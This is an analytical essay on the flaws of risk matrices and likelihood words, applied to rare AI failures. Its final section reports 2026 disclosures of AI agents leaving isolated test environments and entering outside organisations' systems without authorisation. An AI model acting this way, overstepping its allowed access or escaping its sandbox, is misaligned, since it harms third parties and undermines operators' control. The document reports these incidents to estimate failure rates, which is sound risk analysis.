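The numerical boundaries of the "unlikely" category show readers how wide it is, but they do not reduce the compression. Narrower categories do, but they require analysts to estimate frequencies more finely, and for an unprecedented failure analysts may have no evidence for doing so. Rozell accepts that broad labels can work when analysts know too little to rank risks more than very broadly. If nobody can tell whether a failure will happen once in 200 years or once in 5,000, a category that covers both loses little information. But he thinks an analyst who believes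 one risk is larger than another should not give them the same label.

### Rank reversal and the open-ended top category

A matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks above the larger. The Department of Energy's example matrix can show this if we replace radiation doses with deaths and assume, for illustration, that one death counts as "moderate" severity and ten or more count as "high".

| Deaths | Frequency per year | Rating | Class | Expected deaths per year |
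|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | Anticipated, moderate | II | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | Unlikely, high | I | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.00009 | Extremely unlikely, high | II | 0.9 |

The accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss about 80 times larger than the one that kills a single person, but both are in the same class. Its expected loss is also 450 times larger than that of the accident that kills ten people, but it is in a lower class. The matrix still passed the test of weak consistency because that test compares only class I with class IV.

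The main cause is the open-ended top severity category. Ten deaths and 10,000 deaths are both "high", so the rating changes with a twofold difference in frequency but not with a thousandfold difference in harm. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) identifies the same flaw in an oil-drilling matrix. Its top category, "catastrophic", began at $20 million and also covered a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. In one of the paper's examples, a 5 percent chance of losing $250 million is rated yellow, although its expected loss of $12.5 million is larger than that of any red outcome shown.

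An open-ended frequency category can also reverse a ranking. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an older edition of the US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the larger spill gets the higher priority. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel.

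Many of the AI failures that worry people most would be in the top severity category. If that category starts at ten deaths, it covers outcomes from a serious industrial accident to human extinction, a range of nearly nine orders of magnitude. Designers can add categories for thousands, millions and billions of deaths, which would remove the reversal in the table. But the top category will still combine very different outcomes unless the scale runs all the way to extinction.

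Under Cox's first rule, the cell that combines the lowest likelihood with an open-ended severity can be neither red nor green. It includes risks with almost no expected loss, because its likelihood range extends down to zero, and risks with enormous expected losses, because its severity has no upper limit. Even if severity is capped at the world's population of about 8 billion, an accident with a likelihood just under one in a million per year could have an expected loss of almost 8,000 deaths a year. The Department of Energy's matrix puts this cell in class III, which is consistent with the rule, but a reader learns very little from that class about any particular risk in the cell.

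Matrices can also overrate rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a paper by process-safety practitioners, describes corporate matrices that rated severe, unlikely scenarios too conservatively, which led to demands for possibly unwarranted safeguards. A designer can shift the errors in either direction by recolouring the cells on the edge of the matrix, but each of these cells covers such a wide range of risks that any single colour will be wrong for some of them.

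On logarithmic scales, lines of equal expected loss are straight diagonals, so designers can limit the errors by colouring the cells diagonally. Suppose each likelihood and severity category spans exactly one order of magnitude, and analysts number the categories consecutively and add each risk's two numbers. Two risks in the same cell can then differ in expected loss by a factor of up to 100. If two risks' totals differ by one, the risk with the lower total can still be larger, but by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the risk with the higher total is always larger.

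These limits are useful when risks differ by factors of thousands or millions. They disappear if a category has no upper end, and they loosen as categories widen. If likelihood categories span two orders of magnitude, as the Department of Energy's middle ones do, risks in the same cell can differ up to 1,000-fold.

Defenders of matrices can reply that a ranking may be reasonable even if it disagrees with expected loss. Rozell mentions critics who consider expected values too narrow a measure of risk, and Wall gives an example in which the significance of a risk depends on the decision maker. He simulates the possible costs of earthquakes over the next 20 years. A decision maker who treats costs above 20 units as losses finds the risk significant. If the same person raised that threshold to 28 units, the risk would become insignificant, even with the same simulated costs.

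This reply does not justify the ranking in the table of deaths. The accident that kills ten people is about twice as frequent as the one that kills 10,000, so putting it in a higher class requires believing that 10,000 deaths are only about twice as bad as ten. Few people would believe that, even if they become less sensitive to each additional loss. Wall models this diminishing sensitivity by raising losses to the power of 0.7, which makes a loss 1,000 times larger count about 126 times as much.

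Many people would give catastrophes more weight than expected loss does, because a society may never recover from them. Under that weighting, the matrix's error is greater than a factor of 450.

### Dividing one scenario into several

An analyst can improve a rating by splitting one scenario into several, even though nothing becomes safer. Suppose a fire with "high" consequences has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which makes it "unlikely" and puts it in class I. The analyst then replaces it with five equally frequent scenarios, one for each room in which the fire could start. Each has a frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so all five are "extremely unlikely" and in class II, and the building no longer has any class I risks.

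The same thing happens when many sites rate their own risks separately. If 1,000 sites each face an accident with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, every site will rate it "beyond extremely unlikely". The combined frequency across all the sites is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 2,000 years, which is "unlikely".

Krisper discusses a related requirement called subadditivity, under which the measured risk of two events together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Expected losses meet this requirement because analysts can add them, but there is no meaningful way to add five class II ratings and check whether they amount to class I.

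Analysts can partly solve the problem by adding the frequencies of all scenarios with the same outcome before they choose a category, as Mahn and Walker did when they combined three causes of the test-cell fire. Adding frequencies requires at least rough numerical estimates and a decision about which scenarios belong together. That decision is easy for fires in five rooms. It is harder for an AI system that might escape its operators' control in many loosely described ways, because an analyst could reasonably list three scenarios or thirty.

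There can also be good reasons to divide a scenario. Cox points out that analysts cannot categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose an explosion happens once in 2,000 years, and one time in ten it kills 100 people but otherwise kills nobody. An analyst might rate its severity using the usual result of no deaths, the average of ten, or the worst case of 100. Rating the harmless and deadly explosions separately avoids this choice, but the deadly one happens only once in 20,000 years, so it is rated "extremely unlikely" when the explosion as a whole would be rated "unlikely".

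### Scores that depend on arbitrary choices

Many organisations turn their categories into scores, which adds further problems. Thomas and colleagues studied this practice in the oil and gas industry. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527. They excluded 120 published before 2000, then kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

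All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow outcome could have a larger expected loss than red ones. Because of how Thomas and colleagues selected the papers, these figures describe the practice of people who recommend matrices, not of the whole industry.

Five papers used descending scores, which give the lowest numbers to the most likely and most severe outcomes, and 24 used ascending scores, which give them the highest. The choice can change the ranking when analysts multiply the scores. Thomas and colleagues show this with three possible outcomes of a drilling problem, using scores from 1 to 6. The expected losses below use their midpoint for each range of losses, with $50 million assumed for a blowout.

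| Outcome | Probability | Ascending score | Descending score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $2.5 million |

With ascending scores, the highest number has priority, so fluid loss comes first and a blowout last, which is exactly the reverse of the order by expected loss. A blowout comes first if the scores descend instead, because the lowest number then has priority.

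Adding the scores gives the same ranking whichever direction the scale runs, but that ranking wrongly puts fluid loss first among these three outcomes.

The ranking of risks also depends on where the category boundaries are set. Thomas and colleagues varied the width of the probability categories while keeping everything else fixed. If the boundaries start at 1 percent and each is twice the one before, the ascending scores are 25 for loss of well control and 24 for both fluid loss and a blowout. If each boundary is 2.25 times the one before, fluid loss ranks first with 24, followed by loss of well control with 20 and a blowout with 18.

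They also calculated a "lie factor", which compares the growth of a score with the growth of the quantity it represents. A blowout in their example costs four times as much as a loss of well control, but its severity score is only 1.2 times as high. This criticism is weaker than the others because any logarithmic scale compresses large differences, and a reader who knows that each step means a factor of ten can recover them. The criticism applies better to scales with uneven steps, such as the US military's.

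People's habits can compress the scale further. Thomas and colleagues looked for centering bias, a tendency to avoid the extreme categories, in the six papers that gave enough data. They found 83 percent of probability ratings and 52 percent of consequence ratings in the middle of the scale. If people used all levels of a five-level scale equally, the middle three would contain 60 percent of the ratings, so these figures suggest centering for probability but not for consequence. *Risk matrix input data biases* (Smith, Siefert and Drain, 2009) also reports that likelihood ratings in matrices from industry clustered in the middle, and that consequence ratings were systematically too high. Neither pattern proves a bias unless the true risks are known, because an organisation may have few hazards at the extremes.

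Krisper gives the longest list of problems, with 24 entries ranging from choosing which factors to rate to making the final decision. A central complaint is that analysts multiply and add ordinal scores. In one example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which multiply to 4, so it gets the lower score even though it leaks more oil. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year and the plane's at 200, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the plane leaks almost eight times as much as the car rather than twice as much.

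The complaint about arithmetic does not apply to scores with equal logarithmic steps, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's index. Krisper also notes that some of the listed problems, such as overlooking an important factor or waiting years to learn whether a rating was right, affect quantitative methods too.

### Is a flawed matrix still useful?

Talbot (2018), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends matrices mainly as an aid to group work. He says they keep workshops focused, present complex information concisely and prompt discussion, which is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also argues that many readers have taken Cox's paper as a condemnation of matrices when it only advises caution, and that its only table of consequences is a poor example of how to define them.

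Better definitions would make the categories less vague but would not prevent rank reversal, which occurred in the examples above even with exact numbers and clear boundaries. Talbot's point about discussion is stronger, because a conversation about how an accident could happen may be valuable whatever colour the group chooses. Thomas and colleagues concede that any method that generates some discussion of risks will be helpful. But a group could have the same discussion without a matrix. The information services company Wolters Kluwer recommends that teams spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical controls are reliable.

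Other defenders say that matrices communicate well. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that practitioners made this argument to Bratvold after he presented the petroleum review, and that he answered that using matrices means "we are having the wrong conversation". Experiments by the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at the University of Cambridge, give him some support. When members of the public used a matrix to judge which of two risks was numerically worse, they got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. People were also biased towards actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. As an alternative, the Centre tested cells split between two colours.

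There is little direct evidence of how risk matrices affect decisions. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve risk management, and Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that they do. The mathematical examples prove that serious errors are possible, but not how often those errors lead real organisations to make worse decisions than they would have made without a matrix.

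Cox concludes that people should use matrices "only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". For a catastrophic scenario, those explanations would have to include how much harm the top category covers, how the analyst divided the scenarios, and what range of frequencies the analyst considered plausible before choosing a category.

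## Do people mean the same thing by the same likelihood word?

People often attach very different numbers to the same likelihood word, and many still do with the official definitions in front of them. A team may therefore think it has agreed on a rating when its members have very different probabilities in mind. This problem adds to the errors in the previous section, which can occur even when everyone knows the exact frequencies.

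### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951, US intelligence officials told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

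Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the phrase, what odds they had taken it to mean. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest about 80 to 20. This was the office's 29th estimate, so Kent wondered whether the Board's members had only seemed to agree over the previous five months.

It is unclear from the episode why the numbers differed. Two members could have agreed that the chance of an invasion was 50 percent but disagreed about what to call it. They could also have disagreed about Soviet intentions while each accepting "serious possibility" as a fair description of his own view.

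Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to prevent such misunderstandings. They began with 11 phrases, each with its own odds, but decided that the intelligence could not justify such fine distinctions. Their next version had five levels, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). In a note to readers, Kent explained that "unlikely" meant about a 1 in 4 chance. He wanted to reserve "possible", on its own, for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate.

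Kent never got the chart adopted as a standard glossary. One colleague accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision", and critics now make a similar complaint about risk matrices.

A survey from the same period suggests that "serious possibility" was especially ambiguous. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the probabilities that 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers chose for each of 41 expressions, mostly in steps of 10 percentage points. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one. For "serious possibility", only 49 percent of analysts and 55 percent of policy officers were within that range. "Unlikely" met the threshold, with about 80 percent of each group choosing a number within 10 points of 20 percent.

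Wark ran the survey informally and warned that supervisors' attitudes or office discussions could have influenced the answers. The respondents also worked in intelligence or policy, so they had more practice with these words than most readers.

### Official ranges and readers' numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns official probability ranges to its likelihood words. "Very likely" means above 90 percent, "likely" above 66 percent, "unlikely" below 33 percent and "very unlikely" below 10 percent. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", means below 1 percent.

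Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how well readers understood likelihood words. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to estimate the probability its authors intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities they could have meant.

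One group saw no definitions, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it. The table below combines the first two groups, whose text had no ranges, into one and the last two into another.

| Phrase | Official range | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, range beside the word |
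|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text contained only words, the median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. When the text also gave numerical ranges beside the words, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was still well above the official limit. Across the four phrases, 53 percent of estimates were outside the official ranges when the text contained only words, compared with 41 percent when it included the ranges.

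Many readers did not keep the phrases in order, which is a serious problem for an ordinal scale. When they saw only the words, 64 percent put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order. Printing the ranges as well reduced this to 50 percent.

Readers' estimates were also too close to 50 percent. Random mistakes would produce some of this, because an estimate can't be lower than zero, so any large mistake about "below 10 percent" must be an overestimate. But random mistakes by a minority of readers could not move the median for "very unlikely" to 33 percent.

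Double negatives in some of the sentences may have confused readers, but they probably do not explain most of the error. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to balance the phrases, and some came out with double negatives, such as one saying that cyclones were unlikely not to become more intense. A reader who lost track of the negatives would give too high a number. However, estimates for the same phrase did not differ systematically between sentences.

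Later studies found the same pattern in many countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings and made them more similar across languages. Interpretations can differ considerably between languages. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, reports that Chinese interpretations departed further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

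The IPCC's words may be harder to understand because their ranges overlap. An event with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely", but a reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90 percent. US intelligence agencies use a standard, ICD 203, whose ranges do not overlap. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this standard on 924 people, about half of them from Australia, using sentences from intelligence reports.

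The researchers compared four formats: no definitions, a link to the official table, a range that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word, and a range in brackets beside the word. The next table shows the share of estimates that matched the official ranges in this study and in two IPCC studies.

| Study | No definitions | Separate table | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and others' 2012 IPCC survey | 21% | 19% | 30% |
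| Multinational IPCC study | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, ICD 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

Agreement was higher for the intelligence standard in every format. The studies used different sentences, readers and ranges, so the gap does not isolate the harm done by overlapping ranges. But in all three studies, a printed range helped much more than a separate table.

One reason is that people rarely consult the table. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, only 47 percent of those who had the link opened it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. In the multinational study, readers followed the link about 1 time in 8. If a safety report defines "unlikely" once in an appendix, many readers will probably supply their own definition.

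Wintle and colleagues also measured how much each reader's whole range overlapped with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two share 10 points out of a combined 19, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent without definitions, 39 percent with the linked table and 66 percent with brackets. Overlap was lowest for "unlikely", which is probably the word safety analysts need most.

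Training may not solve the problem by itself. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who had learned to associate numbers with particular phrases, still varied as much as other people when the context changed. They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed numbers beside its likelihood words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look scientifically calculated. They later got used to the numbers, and the manager who ran the trial reported that people took more notice of the analysts' judgments.

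### Words for much smaller probabilities

The experiments tested probabilities that are large by the standards of safety analysis. The IPCC's lowest category covers everything below 1 percent, while the Department of Energy divides that range into three categories, the highest of which is "unlikely."

| Source | Meaning of "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| Kent | About 25% |
| Consensus in the survey by Wark | 10% to 30% |
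| IPCC | Less than 33% |
| Department of Energy | 0.01% to 1% per year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.001% to 0.01% per year |

Someone who read the Department of Energy's "unlikely" as a 20 percent chance per year would overestimate the frequency by a factor of between 20 and 2,000. Part of the difference arises because intelligence and climate statements usually give the chance of an event within a stated period, not a yearly rate. Over a facility's 40-year lifetime, the top of the Department's range matches the IPCC's upper limit for "unlikely" of about 33 percent, but the bottom is only 0.4 percent, far lower than most readers would take the word to mean.

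Budescu suggests changing official ranges to fit how people already use the words. He and colleagues calculated new ranges from American readers' usage and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40 percent of estimates fit the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. Changing the ranges works for climate forecasts, where "very unlikely" could cover a wider range without much loss. A nuclear analyst cannot redefine "extremely unlikely" as 5 percent, because the category has to separate accidents expected once in 10,000 years from much more common ones.

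The experiments also could not measure small differences at the bottom of the scale. Wark's respondents chose from 0, 10, 20 and so on, so they would have rounded both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million to 0. On the 11.5-centimetre slider that Budescu and colleagues used, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were only about a millimetre apart. The results therefore show that people misread words for fairly low probabilities, but not how they would choose between "extremely unlikely" and "beyond extremely unlikely".

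### Severe outcomes and negative phrases

People can also read the same likelihood word as a higher probability when it describes a more severe outcome, as Weber and Hilton (1990) and later Harris and Corner (2011) found. A patient would then take "a slight chance of paralysis" to mean a higher probability than "a slight chance of a rash", even if the doctor had the same number in mind for both.

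A risk matrix could count severity twice if people read the same likelihood word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Suppose a manager reads "unlikely" as 5 percent for a minor outage and 10 percent for a fatal explosion. The explosion already gets a higher priority because of its severity category, and the manager then also treats it as twice as likely as the outage. Printing a frequency range for each word leaves the manager less room to do this.

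The effect of severity is hard to isolate because severe events are usually also rare, and people tend to read a likelihood word as a lower number when the event seems rare. A catastrophe that seems both dreadful and far-fetched could therefore raise or lower a reader's estimate. Readers who disagree about how far-fetched it is may adjust their estimates in opposite directions.

Two phrases that stand for the same number can also affect people differently. A negative phrase such as "unlikely" draws attention to reasons the event will not happen, while a positive phrase such as "a small chance" draws attention to reasons it might. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases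 the same numerical probability.

Agreeing on a number would not necessarily remove the difference, since those phrases already stood for the same number. A board may feel reassured if it reads "it is unlikely that the safeguard will fail", but may ask how it could fail if it reads "there is a small chance that the safeguard will fail". The lower categories on the usual safety scales are nearly all negative ("unlikely", "improbable", "extremely unlikely"), so these scales contain only the reassuring version.

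Negative phrases may also affect how much readers trust the experts. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. Participants who read that a climate outcome was "unlikely" perceived less scientific consensus than those who read that it had "a small probability". The IPCC recommends the negative wording. If the result also holds for safety reports, some readers who see an accident described as "unlikely" will think the analysts disagreed, even when the judgment was firm.

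### From readers to raters

Most of these experiments asked people to interpret someone else's likelihood word. An analyst who fills in a risk matrix also has to judge how likely the accident is, so raters can disagree about that too.

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors rated the same hazard very differently, and much of the spread remained after they had time to reflect and learn. Ball and Watt attributed the differences largely to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews, which people seldom state when they give a rating. If so, defining the words better would have removed only part of the spread.

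Raters can disagree about the meaning of the likelihood word, the scope of the scenario, or the facts. The IPCC experiments measured disagreement about meaning. For example, two analysts might both expect a pump to fail once in 500 years, but one calls this "unlikely" and the other "extremely unlikely". A shared table of numerical ranges resolves this kind of disagreement if both analysts use it.

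Disagreement about **scope** arises when people have different events in mind. Budescu and colleagues illustrate this with the IPCC's statement that a major system of Atlantic currents is very unlikely to undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Readers may agree on what "very unlikely" means but not on which changes count as large and abrupt. In the experiment, participants also gave "likely" higher numbers in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" and similar temperatures than in one about a specific amount of sea-level rise. The sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not have been the only cause. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining events as precisely as possible and using probability words mainly for unambiguous events.

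People who agree on what a likelihood word means and on which event they are rating can still hold different beliefs about how likely that event is. For example, one analyst may think the operator will nearly always notice an alarm, while another has seen operators switch alarms off.

These disagreements can combine. In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent to 500 customers, and three raters consider the scenario "the agent deletes a customer's database". They all use the Department of Energy's ranges, so they agree on what the likelihood words mean.

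| Rater | Event the rater has in mind | Believed frequency per customer | Frequency of that event | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One particular customer loses data | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year | Unlikely |
| B | Any of the 500 customers loses data | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 2 per year | Anticipated |
| C | Any of the 500 customers loses data | 1 in 200,000 per year | 1 in 400 per year | Unlikely |

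Raters A and B hold the same belief about the agent but give different ratings because they have different events in mind. Raters A and C give the same rating, although A thinks the agent is 200 times more dangerous to each customer than C does. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that B was the outlier. Although the raters share a definition of the likelihood word, their ratings hide their largest disagreement, which is about how dangerous the agent is.

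Suppose the team now specifies that the scenario covers all 500 customers. Rater A changes to "anticipated", which leaves C alone at "unlikely". The more precise description has reduced the confusion and revealed a real difference of opinion. The team can now ask C for reasons, though a manager who expected clearer scenarios to produce more agreement might see the result as a failure.

Defining likelihood words numerically sometimes exposes disagreement. If Kent's Board had used his later chart in 1951, a member who thought the chance of invasion was 20 percent would have had to write "probably not", and one who thought it was 80 percent, "probable". They would have discovered their disagreement before the estimate reached the State Department, because the chart's levels were narrow compared with the gap between their estimates. A category that spans a factor of 100 can hide much larger differences,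 and raters who want to finish a meeting have little incentive to look for them.

Letting words hide some disagreement may also be useful. Budescu and colleagues note that verbal terms help the IPCC's authors bridge their differences and signal that no single value can summarise the uncertainty. A report with dozens of authors might never appear if they had to agree on exact numbers. But Budescu and colleagues suspect that the words often create more variation among readers than existed among the authors. A quarter of their volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent in a statement about past temperatures, and the researchers doubted that any of the authors had meant that.

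A team can separate these causes by asking each rater, before any discussion, to write down the event they have in mind, a rough frequency, and the main reason for it. If the frequencies match but the words differ, the team needs to clarify the definitions. If the events differ, the team has to rewrite the scenario and ask again. Differences in frequency reflect different beliefs about likelihood only once the raters have the same event in mind.

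None of the climate and intelligence experiments described here used AI failure scenarios, so they give no direct estimate of how much people rating such scenarios would disagree. Raters are likely to differ more over the scope of an AI scenario, because "the system escapes its operators' control" could describe anything from an agent copying one file to an unauthorised server to a permanent loss of control over many systems. Their beliefs about how likely the scenario is may also differ more, because there is no record to settle disagreements about a failure that nobody has seen.

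## Can a failure that has never happened be put in a likelihood category?

An analyst can rate a failure that has never happened, but the absence of past failures rarely justifies a low rating by itself. Supporting a rating of "unlikely" on the Department of Energy's scale would take about 300 years of operation without the failure, and lower ratings would take far more. Analysts therefore base most low ratings on arguments about how a system works, and the chance that such an argument is wrong may be much larger than the failure frequency it estimates.

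### What a clean record rules out

The **rule of three** gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that nobody has observed. If n independent trials pass without the event, its probability per trial is unlikely to be above 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operating on more than 30 patients without complications.

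The rule comes from the chance that all n trials pass without the event, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the event has probability p in each trial. Setting this chance to 5 percent and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound.

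In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The upper bound on each patient's risk of cardiac arrest is 3 percent, because even at that risk there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 100 patients would have one.

For failures that can happen at any moment, years of operation replace trials. A system-year is one system operating for one year, so 30 similar plants that each run for ten years provide 300 system-years. The table applies the rule to the Department of Energy's boundaries.

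| Frequency to rule out | Best rating the record then supports | System-years needed without the event |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 per year | Unlikely | 300 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 per year | Extremely unlikely | 30,000 |
| More than 1 in a million per year | Beyond extremely unlikely | 3 million |

A company that has run one system for three years can rule out only frequencies above once a year.

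The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and some statisticians think analysts should not use it as an estimate. Quigley and colleagues prefer 2/(5n), which gives 0.4 percent for the hospital instead of 3 percent. The choice matters most when analysts multiply several figures. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which has passed 100 tests, and they are needed once a year. Multiplying the upper bounds gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per year, which is "extremely unlikely". Multiplying the lower estimates from the same tests gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is "beyond extremely unlikely".

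*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that conservative bounds can have the opposite of their intended effect in later calculations. It recommends being "candid" instead, which means using everything else known about the event along with the record of no failures. That helps when engineers know a lot about similar equipment. For a new kind of failure, people may disagree more about this other knowledge than about the record.

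Drug regulators already use the rule of three to choose likelihood categories. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies apply it to side effects that did not appear in trials but that patients reported after the drug went on sale. This can put a side effect in a more frequent category than its true rate warrants, because the category depends on the size of the trials as well as on the drug. If 300 people took part in the trials, the upper bound is 1 in 100, and if 3,000 did, it is 1 in 1,000.

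### Testing software for very rare failures

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years. Even then they would have seen only one failure, which is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

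Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, model an observer who has no prior beliefs about a program and has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To be equally confident of a further billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, or to have started with strong reasons for trusting the program.

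Fixing faults as they appear improves a program's reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, which leaves the rare ones still hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so gaining confidence in the repaired program through testing requires another long run.

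A record of success with earlier products gives only modest support for expecting the next one to succeed. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the chance of failure on the ninth attempt is therefore 1 in 10. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the ninth product resembles the first eight.

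Some software is very reliable. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by operating very many copies, and a safety rating has to be made before a system has been used that widely.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can show the same reliability in 16 days. AI developers can also speed up testing by running thousands of tasks in parallel, which would be impossible with a chemical plant. The tests still have to resemble real use, and someone has to check whether each result was a failure.

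### Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Raters can use these cases to compare a likelihood category with an actual count.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had left an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The models also used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more in other tests.

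Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

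A strict count of these two disclosures gives four incidents, one involving Hugging Face and three involving the organisations in Anthropic's review. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, about a year and a half before the review. If OpenAI's exposure was similar, the two companies had about three developer-years between them, or about 1.3 incidents per developer-year. That rate is far above 1 in 100 per year, the threshold for the "anticipated" category, so the failure belongs in that category.

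The estimate is rough, partly because it includes only companies that reported an incident. If 20 other developers had each run similar tests for five years without one, the rate would fall to 4 in 103 developer-years, or about 0.04 per year, with a 95 percent lower bound of about 0.013. Both figures are still "anticipated". However, Anthropic's three incidents all depended on the same misconfiguration, and an analyst could reasonably count them as one. The lower bound would then be about 0.003 per year with the 20 extra developers, which is "unlikely", and about 0.12 with only the original three developer-years.

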